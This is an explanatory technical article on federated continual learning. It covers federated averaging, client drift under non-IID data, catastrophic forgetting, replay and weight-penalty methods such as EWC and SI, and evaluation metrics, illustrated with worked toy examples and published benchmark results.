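# Federated continual learning: training models over time on data that stay on separate devices

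## Federated learning and continual learning, the two methods being combined

Federated continual learning is a branch of machine learning that trains one shared model on data kept on many separate devices or in separate institutions, and continues training it as those data change. Several hospitals might use it to build a diagnostic model together without exchanging patient records, and later to add a new disease to the model without making it worse at diagnosing the old ones. The method combines two fields that developed mostly separately. Federated learning handles data spread over many places, but usually assumes that the data don't change. Continual learning is designed for data that arrive over time, usually on the assumption that they all arrive in one place. In *Federated Continual Learning*, a survey of the combined field, Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues (2026) treat both assumptions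 as limits of the older methods.

### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A phone holds its owner's photos and everything the owner types, including passwords. Such data is excellent for training, say, a keyboard to predict the next word, and public text is a poor substitute because people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia. But copying it all to a data centre takes a lot of bandwidth and creates a large store of private material. McMahan's team proposed sending the model to the phones instead. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting update.

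Organisations soon took an interest too. Hospitals and banks often have good reason to learn from each other's data, but confidentiality rules or the law forbid them to share records, and even a single company may be unable to combine data from its different regions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" learning, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from "cross-silo" learning, with about 2 to 100 organisations. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out. An organisation is almost always reachable and can store information between rounds, which some of the methods below require.

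In both cases the devices or institutions are the *clients*, and a coordinating *server* runs the training in *rounds*. The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from the 2016 paper. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients. Phones typically qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
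3. Each client trains the model on its own data by gradient descent: it works out which small change to the weights would reduce the model's errors on a few examples, makes that change, and repeats.
4. The clients send back their new weights and keep their data.
5. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to how much data it has. The average is the model for the next round.

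For phones, Avent and co-authors give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, with training taking one to ten days. The returned weights can still reveal something about the data they were trained on, a problem covered in a later section.

What the procedure tries to minimise is easy to write down. Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in total, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average error, or loss, of a model with weights $w$ on that client's examples. The objective is

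$$\min_w f(w) = \frac{n_1}{n}\, F_1(w) + \frac{n_2}{n}\, F_2(w) + \dots + \frac{n_K}{n}\, F_K(w),$$

where $K$ is the number of clients. Because of the factors $n_k/n$, $f$ is just the ordinary average loss over everybody's data. So the target is the model that one would get by collecting all the data in one place, and the question is how close FedAvg comes.

A toy case shows both the averaging and what can go wrong with it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 records, which gives them shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Let the model be a single number $w$, with these losses:

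$$F_A = \tfrac{3}{2}(w-10)^2, \qquad F_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2, \qquad F_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

Left alone, A would choose 10, B would choose 4 and C would choose 1. The server sends out $w=0$, and each hospital takes one gradient step, subtracting 0.1 times the slope of its loss. The slopes at 0 are −30, −4 and −1, so the hospitals return 3.0, 0.4 and 0.1. The server computes

$$0.1 \times 3.0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.48,$$

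and the next round starts from 0.48. (An unweighted average would be about 1.17, since A's 100 records would count for as much as C's 600.) With a single local step per round, this is exactly the step that gradient descent on the pooled records would take, and further rounds lead to $w=4$, where the pooled loss is lowest.

In practice, one step per round is far too slow because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and co-authors tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. With one step per round, a small image-recognition network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. When each client made five passes over its own data per round, in batches of ten, the network needed 20 rounds. Both figures are for shuffled data, where each client held a random sample of all ten digits.

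### Non-IID data and client drift

Real clients do not hold fair samples of the overall data. Their data are *non-IID* (not "independent and identically distributed"), meaning that the distribution differs from client to client, so a client's own loss $F_k$ may be a very poor approximation of the overall loss $f$. Avent and co-authors list several ways clients' data can differ. The mix of labels can vary (kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos), and so can the inputs (people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths). The same label can look different in different places, as parked cars do where it snows. Two people can attach different labels to the same input, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence. Some clients also have much more data than others. Finally, each client's distribution can shift over time, which is the problem continual learning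 addresses.

When McMahan and co-authors gave most clients only two of the ten digits, training took 229 rounds instead of 20. They still saw the result as a sign of robustness, because single steps needed 483 rounds. It is rather surprising that averaging networks trained on different pairs of digits works at all, but the speed-up fell from about 31-fold to about 2-fold.

The toy hospitals show why. If each one trains until its own loss can fall no further, they return 10, 4 and 1 whatever the server sent them. The server then averages these to 2.8 in every round, but the best value for the pooled records is 4. Hospital A's loss is three times as steep as the others', so A's value has a lot of weight in the best pooled value. But a finished local model contains no information about how steep its loss was. Stopping earlier helps only partly. With five local steps of size 0.1, the rounds settle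 near 3.5.

In *client drift*, each client's model moves during local training towards the optimum for its own data, and the average of those optima is generally not the optimum for everyone. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that drift slows FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. FedAvg can compensate with smaller steps, but then it needs more rounds. In their remedy, each client keeps an estimate of the direction in which its data pull the model, and corrects each local step by the difference between that direction and the average across all clients. In theory this works however different the clients are, but each client has to store its estimate between rounds, which hospitals can do but phones mostly cannot.

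In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy FedAvg loses when clients hold different classes of data. They split three datasets over ten clients so that each client held a single class. Compared with ordinary training, FedAvg lost up to 11 percentage points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 55 on spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the loss on CIFAR-10 was about 15 points. They also proved a bound on how far FedAvg's weights can differ from those of ordinary training. The bound grows with the distance between each client's mix of classes and the mix in the whole population.

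Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, varied label skew in steps across 30 clients, using a measure that runs from 0 (every client has the same mix of classes) towards 1. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg reached 66.1% accuracy at 0, 63.4% at 0.5 and 43.2% at 0.9, against 70.5% for a model trained on pooled data. The number of rounds it needed to get near its own best result rose from 5 to 15. Differences in the inputs or in the amount of data per client barely changed the CIFAR-10 results, although very heavy input noise ruined the models trained on tables of numbers. FedProx, a popular variant that penalises clients for moving far from the server's model, scored 44.3% at the highest label skew, a gain over FedAvg smaller than the spread between runs.

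So moderate skew does little harm, but extreme label skew does a lot. A stream that brings new classes to different clients at different times tends to produce extreme label skew. The basic problem also remains. *Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) is still motivated by slow convergence under drift, and *Initialization Is Critical* (2026), on forecasting electricity demand, still describes FedAvg and its common variants as insufficient when users differ.

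### Continual learning

Continual learning means training a model on a stream of data whose distribution changes. Researchers usually divide the stream into stages called *tasks*, each of which might introduce new classes or a new kind of input. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network trained only on new data quickly loses most of what it could do before.

Forgetting in neural networks turned out to be worse than early researchers expected. According to the history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) then trained simple networks on one set of data after another and saw drastic losses after only a little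 training on the new set. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in modern deep networks in 2013. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. When the network trains on the new task alone, the loss doesn't include the old task, so the weights change to fit the new task even if performance on the old one gets worse.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) classifies client drift as a form of forgetting caused by differences between clients rather than between tasks. Consistent with this, Zhao and co-authors found that a network they had pretrained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy when they continued training it with FedAvg on clients with skewed data.

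Companies often keep all their data and retrain from scratch, but this is expensive, and it is impossible where the old data are gone. Another approach is to protect the old abilities while training on the new data, but a network that protects them too well stops learning. This is the *stability-plasticity* trade-off, an idea that goes back to Stephen Grossberg (1982). Average accuracy may not reveal it, because a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one.

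The difficulty of the problem depends on what the model must infer when someone uses it. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguished three settings that have since become standard.

- **Task-incremental learning:** the model always knows which task it faces. Someone who learns the piano and then the violin never has to wonder which instrument is in front of them.
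- **Domain-incremental learning:** the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as in learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow. Nobody tells the model which conditions it is in, but it does not have to name them either.
- **Class-incremental learning:** new classes keep arriving, and the model must tell all of them apart. After learning cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, it has to distinguish a cat from a cow.

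The same stream of data can serve for all three types of incremental learning. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) split the ten MNIST digits into five pairs, trained a small network on one pair after another, and then tested it on three different questions.

| Setting | Question about a test image | Trained pair by pair, no remedy | Trained on all digits at once |
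|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known. Which of its two digits is this? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown. Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The 19.9% is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. Suppose the pairs are 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. While the network trains on 2s and 3s, "0" and "1" are never the right answer, so training steadily pushes it away from giving them. Even without that effect, a harder problem would remain. The network learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, but it never saw 1s and 2s together, so it never learned to tell them apart. This does not matter in the task-incremental setting, because the model never has to choose between digits from different pairs. The class-incremental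 setting is the hardest of the three because the model has to make that choice, so even preserving each old skill perfectly would not be enough.

Researchers usually group remedies for forgetting into three families, as in *Gated subspace alignment with drift compensation for parameter-efficient Class-Incremental Learning*. Regularisation methods penalise changes to the model that would harm old tasks, typically changes to the weights those tasks depend on most. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. The third family gives each task some parameters of its own, which later training cannot overwrite.

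The families do not perform equally well when the model must tell all classes apart. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, scored 99.1% on digits in the task-incremental setting but 20.6% in the class-incremental one, hardly better than using no continual learning method. Replaying 100 stored examples per digit raised the class-incremental score to 88.8%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, the weight penalty reached 8.2% and replay 37.6%, against 49.8% for training on everything at once. Replay helps because the model trains on classes from different tasks together. The other approach that did well keeps a summary or a small generative model of each class and compares new images with all of them. The networks were small, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's large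 pretrained models, but the reason for the gap does not depend on size.

Replay also has the most obvious drawback, since it requires keeping the old examples or a model good enough to imitate them. Van de Ven and Tolias pointed out in 2019 that memory limits or privacy concerns can rule out storing the examples.

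## What federated continual learning is and why it is harder than either part

These limits on replay are normal in a federated system, where nobody has a central store of data to retrain the model on. In their survey *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect forgetting to be worse on separate devices than in one place, because no device can see another's data and many are too weak to run methods designed for a central computer.

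The idea of combining the two fields took shape between 2019 and 2021, with one clear precursor. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Partitioned Variational Inference*, covered both federated and continual learning with one method of approximate Bayesian inference, but demonstrated it on each separately. *Lifelong Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2019) then proposed that robots learning to navigate should build on one another's experience through a shared model in the cloud. Later that year, Shoham, Avidor and colleagues, in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, pointed out that a client training on its own data damages what the model learned from other clients, much as training on task B damages what a model learned from task A. But an ordinary federated client can return in later rounds, which gives the model many chances to relearn what it lost, while a continual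 learner meets each task only once.

The name and first formal definition come from Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer*. Their example is also a network of hospitals, where one learns to recognise COVID-19 on CT scans and the others benefit. Some researchers say "continual federated learning" instead, usually meaning the same thing.

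### The formal problem

Suppose there are $K$ clients and $T$ tasks. Let $D(k,t)$ be the data that client $k$ holds during task $t$, with $n_{k,t}$ examples, and let $n_t$ be the number of examples that all clients together hold for that task. As before, $F$ stands for average loss, so $F_{k,t}(w)$ is the loss of a model with weights $w$ on $D(k,t)$. After task $t$, the shared model should solve

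$$\min_w \; \sum_{s=1}^{t} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_{k,s}}{n_s}\, F_{k,s}(w).$$

The inner sum is FedAvg's objective for a single task. The outer sum runs over all tasks so far and gives each the same weight, however much data it had. *Federated Orthogonal Training* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2023) uses this objective and requires that $D(k,t)$ be available only while the clients train on task $t$. Afterwards, neither the clients nor the server can access it. Other researchers relax this rule by letting each client keep a small memory of old examples.

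Federated continual learning is harder than either part because old data become unavailable and no single device holds all the current data. With 20 clients and ten tasks, the final objective has 200 terms, one for each client and task. During the tenth task, each client can compute only one term, and the server can compute none. In ordinary federated learning, the terms are also spread over the clients, but some client can still compute each one, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. In ordinary continual learning, the old terms can no longer be computed, but the learner has all the current data in one place and can choose a memory that represents all of the old data.

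Definitions differ. Yoon and co-authors wanted a separate model for each client, with the server passing useful knowledge between them, whereas most later work trains one shared model, as in the objective above. Bakman and co-authors score each task separately, which is the easier task-incremental setting. In class-incremental learning, the loss has to cover every class seen so far. Clients may also reach task 3 at different times, which a later section covers.

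The equal weights are also a choice. Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, define forgetting as the gap between a model's loss on some old data and the lowest loss that any earlier version of the model achieved on them. They then ask for a model that does well on the current data and forgets little:

$$\min_w \; L_t(w) + \lambda \sum_{s<t} \bigl( L_s(w) - \text{best earlier loss on } s \bigr),$$

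where $L_s$ is the loss over all clients' data from period $s$. The best earlier loss is a fixed number and does not affect which $w$ wins. So penalising forgetting amounts to adding the old losses back in with weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ every period counts equally, and with $\lambda=0$ the past doesn't count at all.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number $w$, and each client's loss is the squared distance from $w$ to its target. In task 1, client A's target is 0 and client B's is 2. In task 2, the targets change to 4 and 6, respectively. Both clients have the same amount of data and keep nothing from task 1.

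During task 1, A trains until it reaches 0, B trains until it reaches 2, and the server averages these to 1. The average loss is then 1, which is the best that any single number can do for these two targets. During task 2 the clients return 4 and 6, the server arrives at 5, and the loss on the current task is again 1. But the loss on task 1 has become

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(5-0)^2 + (5-2)^2\right] = 17.$$

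| Model | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=1$ (after task 1) | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| $w=5$ (after task 2) | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| $w=3$ (best for both) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

FedAvg finds the exact optimum within each task because A and B have equally steep losses. In the earlier toy case, the hospitals' losses differed in steepness, which averaging ignores. Here the failure comes entirely from the order in which the data arrived.

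In this example, the server could have avoided forgetting task 1 by storing two numbers. The average loss is $(w-1)^2+1$ on task 1 and $(w-5)^2+1$ on task 2. If the server had stored the first parabola's minimum point and curvature, it could have minimised the sum of the two losses and found $w=3$. Real networks have millions of weights, and their losses are not parabolas, so a summary like this becomes an approximation, often a poor one.

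### Forgetting over time and forgetting across clients

The jump from 1 to 17 is forgetting over time. The example also shows forgetting across clients, where averaging overwrites part of what one client has just learned. After A trains on task 2, its model fits its own data perfectly, but when the server averages A's 4 with B's 6, A's loss on that task rises from 0 to 1. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Continual Learning via Knowledge Fusion*, named the two kinds "temporal" and "spatial" catastrophic forgetting. They attribute both to the model never training on the whole dataset at once, because the missing data are either in the past or on another device.

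*FlashbackCL* (Ojewale, Chis and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between one client's loss at one time and the overall average loss into two parts. The first compares the client with the average client at that time, and the second compares that time with the average over all times. In the example, the final model $w=5$ has an overall average loss of 9. A's loss on its task 1 data is 25, which is 16 above the average. Of those 16 points, 8 arise because A's task 1 target is further from the model than B's, and 8 because the task 1 targets are further from it on average than the task 2 targets. For B the parts are −8 and +8, so B's loss on task 1 equals the overall average of 9, even though the model has also moved away from B's old target. A client's loss alone therefore doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

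Yang and co-authors also tried to separate the two experimentally. They ran plain FedAvg with three clients, each of which trained on three tasks made from CIFAR-100. They independently varied how much the clients differed and how much the tasks differed, in twelve combinations. They measured retention over time by dividing a client's accuracy on its first task after training on later tasks by its accuracy right after the first. They measured retention across clients by dividing the averaged model's accuracy on a client's test data by the accuracy of that client's own model before averaging.

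When all clients and tasks had the same mix of data, the models forgot nothing and kept improving. When each task brought new classes, retention over time fell to zero, even if the clients had identical mixes of data. Averaging did almost no damage in the runs with identical mixes, because the clients' models were similar and forgot the same things. Averaging caused the greatest loss when the clients had no classes in common but each client's own data stayed the same from task to task. So forgetting over time and forgetting from averaging can each occur almost without the other, at least in a system of three clients.

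The ratio for averaging probably overstates the damage, though. With no shared classes, a client's own model only had to handle that client's 30 classes, while the averaged model had to handle all 90 classes from three clients. Some of the drop comes from this harder task. Similarly, in the toy example, no single number can fit both A's 4 and B's 6, so only a larger model or a separate model for each client could remove the loss of 1.

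In practice, the two kinds of forgetting also make each other worse. Yang and co-authors note that clients begin each new task from the averaged model, so they start without whatever averaging destroyed. *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem* (2026) attributes part of the forgetting of past tasks to clients whose non-IID data pull the model in different directions. *Lifecycle-Aware Federated Continual Learning in Mobile Autonomous Systems* (2026) derives a lower bound on long-term degradation that combines drift from averaging with memories that cover less and less of the past. The theory is meant as qualitative design guidance, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

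Clients can also harm each other's learning of new tasks. Yoon and co-authors trained a model to recognise handwritten digits while it received parameters from another client. The model started out more accurate and learned faster if the other client had trained on photographs of house numbers, but it did worse than it would have alone if that client had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. A federated system therefore needs a way to choose what to share, which a single continual learner does not.

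### Why stored examples help less when clients hold them

Replay was the strongest of the simple remedies in the central experiments described earlier. Bakman and co-authors tested how much of that benefit remains when the stored examples are spread over clients. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time, both centrally and with FedAvg, and compared average forgetting with and without replay. Replaying 100 stored images reduced forgetting by 2.71 points in central training, while replaying 125 images spread over the clients reduced it by 0.48 points in federated training.

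Bakman and co-authors label these figures "improvement", meaning less forgetting, not higher accuracy. They do not state how they divided the data among clients in this test or how often they repeated it. In their main experiments on the same dataset, forgetting under FedAvg, with and without replay, had a spread of 0.4 to 2.2 points across three runs, so the federated gain of 0.48 may well be noise. This comparison is limited evidence, but the main experiments point the same way. There, 50 clients stored 50 images in total. When every client had a fair sample of the classes, replay cut forgetting from 13.6 to 11.7 points. When each client had at most two classes per task, replay raised forgetting from 10.5 to 14.8 points and lowered accuracy by four points. Replay still helped under such skew on Mini-ImageNet, another set of photographs in 100 classes, where it cut forgetting from 32.9 to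 24.4 points.

Several things probably contribute to the gap. In central training, any step can use any stored image, and one batch can mix old classes with each other and with new ones. A client can use only the few images it has stored. If one client keeps a picture of a bicycle and another a picture of a bowl, neither is trained to tell the two apart. A client with one or two old images can also memorise them, which does little to help the model recognise the rest of the class. Since only half the clients took part in each round, half of the stored images were usually unused.

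Larger memories alone would not solve a further problem. Each client looks for weights that work for its own old and new data, but Bakman and co-authors point out that the average of these weights can still be bad for all clients' old data taken together. In the toy example, if A's loss on task 1 is three times as steep and both clients keep all their old data, A settles at 1 and B at 4. The server then gets 2.5, while the best value for all the data is 2. This is the client drift of the previous section, and it makes the model worse on task 1 even though neither client has deleted any data.

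### Borderline cases

The maker of a phone keyboard might retrain its word-prediction model every few months. If each retraining starts from scratch on the data currently on the phones, this is ordinary federated learning done repeatedly. It becomes federated continual learning if training continues from the previous version and the new version should still handle last year's language. The "tasks" are then periods of time with no marked boundaries, and Ojewale and co-authors argue that most drift on real devices is like this.

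The study by Dupuy and co-authors is close to the keyboard case. They used 50 weeks of transcribed requests to Amazon's Alexa voice assistant from 10,000 devices, divided into ten windows of five weeks, and updated a language model at the end of each window. Storing 100 old requests per device worked best for most ways of choosing them, and storing even ten was clearly better than storing none. With two ways of choosing the 100, the updated model even beat one trained on all ten windows at once. Storing 1,000 made the model worse, because on most devices the old requests then outnumbered the new ones and the model overfitted to them. So forgetting did harm the model on a realistic stream, but storing a modest number of old requests prevented most of the harm. It is not surprising that this differs from Bakman and co-authors' result, because the Alexa windows all contain the same kind of request,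 while their image tasks have no classes in common.

When hospitals join one at a time, the overall mix of data changes even though each hospital's own data might stay the same. If the earlier hospitals keep their records and continue to take part, this is still ordinary federated learning with a larger $K$. It becomes continual when earlier members leave, delete records or stop training, because their terms in the objective are then unavailable. *Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by letting clients come and go at any time, and sorts them into clients with only old knowledge, only new knowledge or both. In the formal problem, some $D(k,t)$ are then empty and the set of clients depends on $t$.

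The definition works less well for a user whose old habits ought to be forgotten. If someone changes jobs and no longer writes about the old one, the objective with equal weights still penalizes any loss of accuracy on the old vocabulary. In the toy example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.25 moves the best value from 3 to 4.2, closer to the current targets, but someone has to decide which $\lambda$ is right.

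Ojewale and co-authors found a version of this problem in Flashback, a federated method that protects each class according to how many examples of it the clients have reported so far. That count never falls, so Flashback keeps protecting classes that have disappeared. Their version lets old counts fade and adds replay, among other changes. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, it reached 55.7% to 57.5% accuracy, against about 52% for Flashback. But when they tested the components separately, replay was the critical one, so the gain is weak evidence that letting old counts fade helps.

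Training across several data centres on pooled data is not federated learning, although it may use the same averaging. The operator can shuffle pooled data so that every machine gets a representative sample, and can send old examples to any machine. If the operator discards old data as new data arrive, the problem is continual learning. It would also be federated if, for example, national laws kept each centre's data in its own country.

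### Measuring success

Average accuracy can hide a few badly served clients as easily as it hides forgetting. A set of three measures comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, a benchmark that a later section uses to compare methods. Let $a_{k,s,t}$ be the accuracy on client $k$'s test examples from task $t$ after stage $s$ of training. At the end of training, client $k$'s average over all tasks is

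$$b_k = \frac{a_{k,T,1} + a_{k,T,2} + \dots + a_{k,T,T}}{T},$$

and *final average accuracy* is the mean of $b_1, \dots, b_K$.

*Average forgetting* starts from the best accuracy that the model reached on a client's test examples from one task, at any stage since the client first met that task. The drop from there to the end of training is

$$d_{k,t} = \max_{s\,\ge\,\tau_{k,t}} a_{k,s,t} \;-\; a_{k,T,t},$$

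where $\tau_{k,t}$ is the stage at which client $k$ first trained on task $t$. Average forgetting is the mean of these drops over all clients and tasks.

Papers compute forgetting differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. Bakman and co-authors measure the drop from the accuracy right after the task, while the HERO formula measures it from the best accuracy since. If accuracy on a task is 80% at first, rises to 85% two tasks later and ends at 60%, Bakman's formula gives 20 points of forgetting and HERO's gives 25. Bakman's formula also leaves out the last task, which the model has had no time to forget. HERO's includes it, which alone makes average forgetting a tenth lower in a run of ten tasks.

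Low forgetting can also mean that the model learned little in the first place. In HERO's easiest setting on CIFAR-100, a method called TARGET had 36 points of forgetting and FedAvg had 57, but TARGET finished with lower accuracy, 33% against 37%.

To isolate forgetting over time, Ojewale and co-authors fix a test set for each phase of the stream and record how accuracy on it changes between the end of that phase and the end of later ones. They describe this measure as unaffected by differences between clients. The test set is the same for every client, but the model is still an average of models from clients that differ, so damage from averaging can affect the score.

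The third HERO measure is *bottom-10% client accuracy*, the mean of $b_k$ over the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy (at least one client). If a model scores 50% at 18 hospitals and 10% at two, the average over all 20 is 46%, close to what most hospitals get, but the bottom-10% accuracy is 10%.

This measure is useful but noisy, because the bottom 10% of the benchmark's 20 clients is only two clients. Some clients will always score lowest by chance, even if the model serves everyone equally well. When the clients' data were almost identical, FedAvg's bottom-10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 3 points below its average, and chance may explain much of that gap. When the data were strongly skewed and clients received the tasks in different orders, the gap was about 9.5 points.

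## Protecting old knowledge in the model's weights

Restricting how new training changes the model's weights can reduce forgetting without old examples. In the one-parameter example, the server could have stored the minimum and curvature of the old loss. Penalty methods do roughly the same for every weight in a network. Other methods confine new training to directions that old tasks don't use, or give each task some weights of its own.

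### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss $F$ on the new task:

$$\min_w \; F(w) + \lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

Here $w^*$ is the model after the old tasks, $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ to those tasks, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

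Shoham and colleagues rely on a reading of this penalty as a second-order approximation of the old loss. If $w^*$ is a minimum of the old loss, the slope there is zero, so what matters nearby is the curvature. A model with a million weights has a trillion curvature values, one for each pair of weights. EWC keeps only the million that describe each weight on its own. It estimates each of these from the old examples, by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the label. (This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.)

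The original version of EWC adds another set of importance values for every task. Online EWC merges them into one running estimate and uses a decay factor between 0 and 1 to shrink the contribution of older tasks. *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) describes this method for clients with little memory. The decay also suits the user who changes jobs, because protection of the old vocabulary fades.

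Synaptic intelligence (SI) computes importance during training, so it needs no separate pass over the data afterwards:

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{l<t} \frac{s_i^l}{(\Delta_i^l)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The numerator $s_i^l$ is how much of the fall in the loss during task $l$ came from moving weight $i$, $\Delta_i^l$ is how far the weight moved, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if the loss is $3(w-2)^2$ and $w$ starts at 0, training moves $w$ by 2 and the loss falls by 12. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the importance is $12/4=3$, which is the coefficient that sets how steep the parabola is. But a weight that starts at its best value never moves, so SI gives it an importance of zero however steep the loss is.

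In a federated system, the question is whose data should determine the importance. Suppose that client B's loss on task 1 in the one-parameter example now counts threefold, so that it is $3(w-2)^2$, and everything else stays the same. A's targets are 0 and then 4, and B's are 2 and then 6. The best single value for all four losses is the mean of the targets weighted by steepness:

$$\frac{1\times 0 + 3\times 2 + 1\times 4 + 1\times 6}{1+3+1+1} = \frac{16}{6} \approx 2.67.$$

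If each client uses its own penalty, A minimises $(w-4)^2 + w^2$ and returns 2, while B minimises $(w-6)^2 + 3(w-2)^2$ and returns 3. The server averages these to get 2.5. Both penalties match the old losses exactly, so the error comes only from the averaging, which gives the clients equal weight even though B's combined loss has twice the curvature of A's.

The server can instead add the clients' penalties. Since $w^2 + 3(w-2)^2 = 4(w-1.5)^2 + 3$, the pooled penalty has importance 4 and centre 1.5. Each client then adds half of it, $2(w-1.5)^2$, to its task 2 loss.

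| Penalty during task 2 | A returns | B returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client's own importance and old optimum | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Pooled importance, centred at 1.5 | 2.33 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Pooled importance, centred on the averaged task 1 model | 2 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With the right centre, the average is exactly the joint optimum because both clients' losses are now equally steep. It would fail again if the task 2 losses differed in steepness. In the last row, the pooled penalty is anchored at 1, the average the server would have computed after task 1 from the clients' results of 0 and 2. This gives a worse result than not pooling at all. To find the right centre, the server needs two sums for each weight. One is the sum of the importance values (here 4), and the other is the sum of the importance values multiplied by the clients' old optima (here 6). Dividing the second by the first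 gives the centre, $6/4=1.5$.

*PMF-CL* (2026) contains the general version of this calculation. It replaces each importance with a matrix $H_{k,s}$ that bounds the curvature of client $k$'s loss on task $s$, and combines these with the local optima $w^*_{k,s}$:

$$w^* = \Bigl(\sum_{k,s} H_{k,s}\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_{k,s} H_{k,s}\, w^*_{k,s}.$$

The download is as small as in FedAvg, but the upload is much larger because a full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights.

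Practical versions therefore send only diagonals. In FedCurv, which Shoham and co-authors designed for ordinary federated learning, clients send their importance values along with their weights, and each client's penalty protects the weights that matter to the others. According to *Distributed Continual Learning* (2024), this doubles the bandwidth. That paper's alternative, FedFish, uses importance when combining models rather than in the training loss. A client keeps more of its own value for weights that matter to its past tasks and takes more of the average for the rest. This avoids sending importance values, but clients don't learn which weights matter to the others. DP-FedEPC, the method in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026), keeps a single importance estimate at the server, built from estimates that the hospitals send with differential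 privacy. It anchors the penalty at the latest consolidated model, so by the argument above it depends on that model being close to the best one for the old tasks.

Experiments support the diagnosis that local importance estimates are inadequate when clients' data differ. In *FedSSI*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) added EWC, SI and two other methods to each client's training under FedAvg. When the clients had the same mix of data, EWC and SI improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 10%. When the mixes differed strongly, most of the gain disappeared, and SI's gain shrank the most. On skewed CIFAR-10, SI reached 39.3% accuracy, against 36.7% for plain FedAvg. The gain is not reliable even with identical mixes. In that setting, Bakman and colleagues measured 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 both with and without local EWC.

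The remedy in FedSSI is to let some information from other clients into the importance estimate. After a task, each client trains a temporary copy $v$ of the shared model $w$ on that task's data, minimising

$$F_k(v) + \frac{q}{2}\,\lVert v - w\rVert^2,$$

and computes SI importance from the copy's training. The client then discards the copy, which costs about a fortieth of the training for a task and no communication. A large $q$ pulls the copy towards the shared model, and a small $q$ lets it fit the client's own data. Li and co-authors varied this pull and the skew together. Their skew parameter $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the classes are split, from 0.1 (very unevenly) to 100 (almost equally). The final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

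| Skew | $q=2$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 42.6% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| $\alpha=1$ | 51.3% | 51.2% | 49.2% |
| $\alpha=10$ | 60.1% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=100$ | 61.3% | 63.0% | 63.9% |

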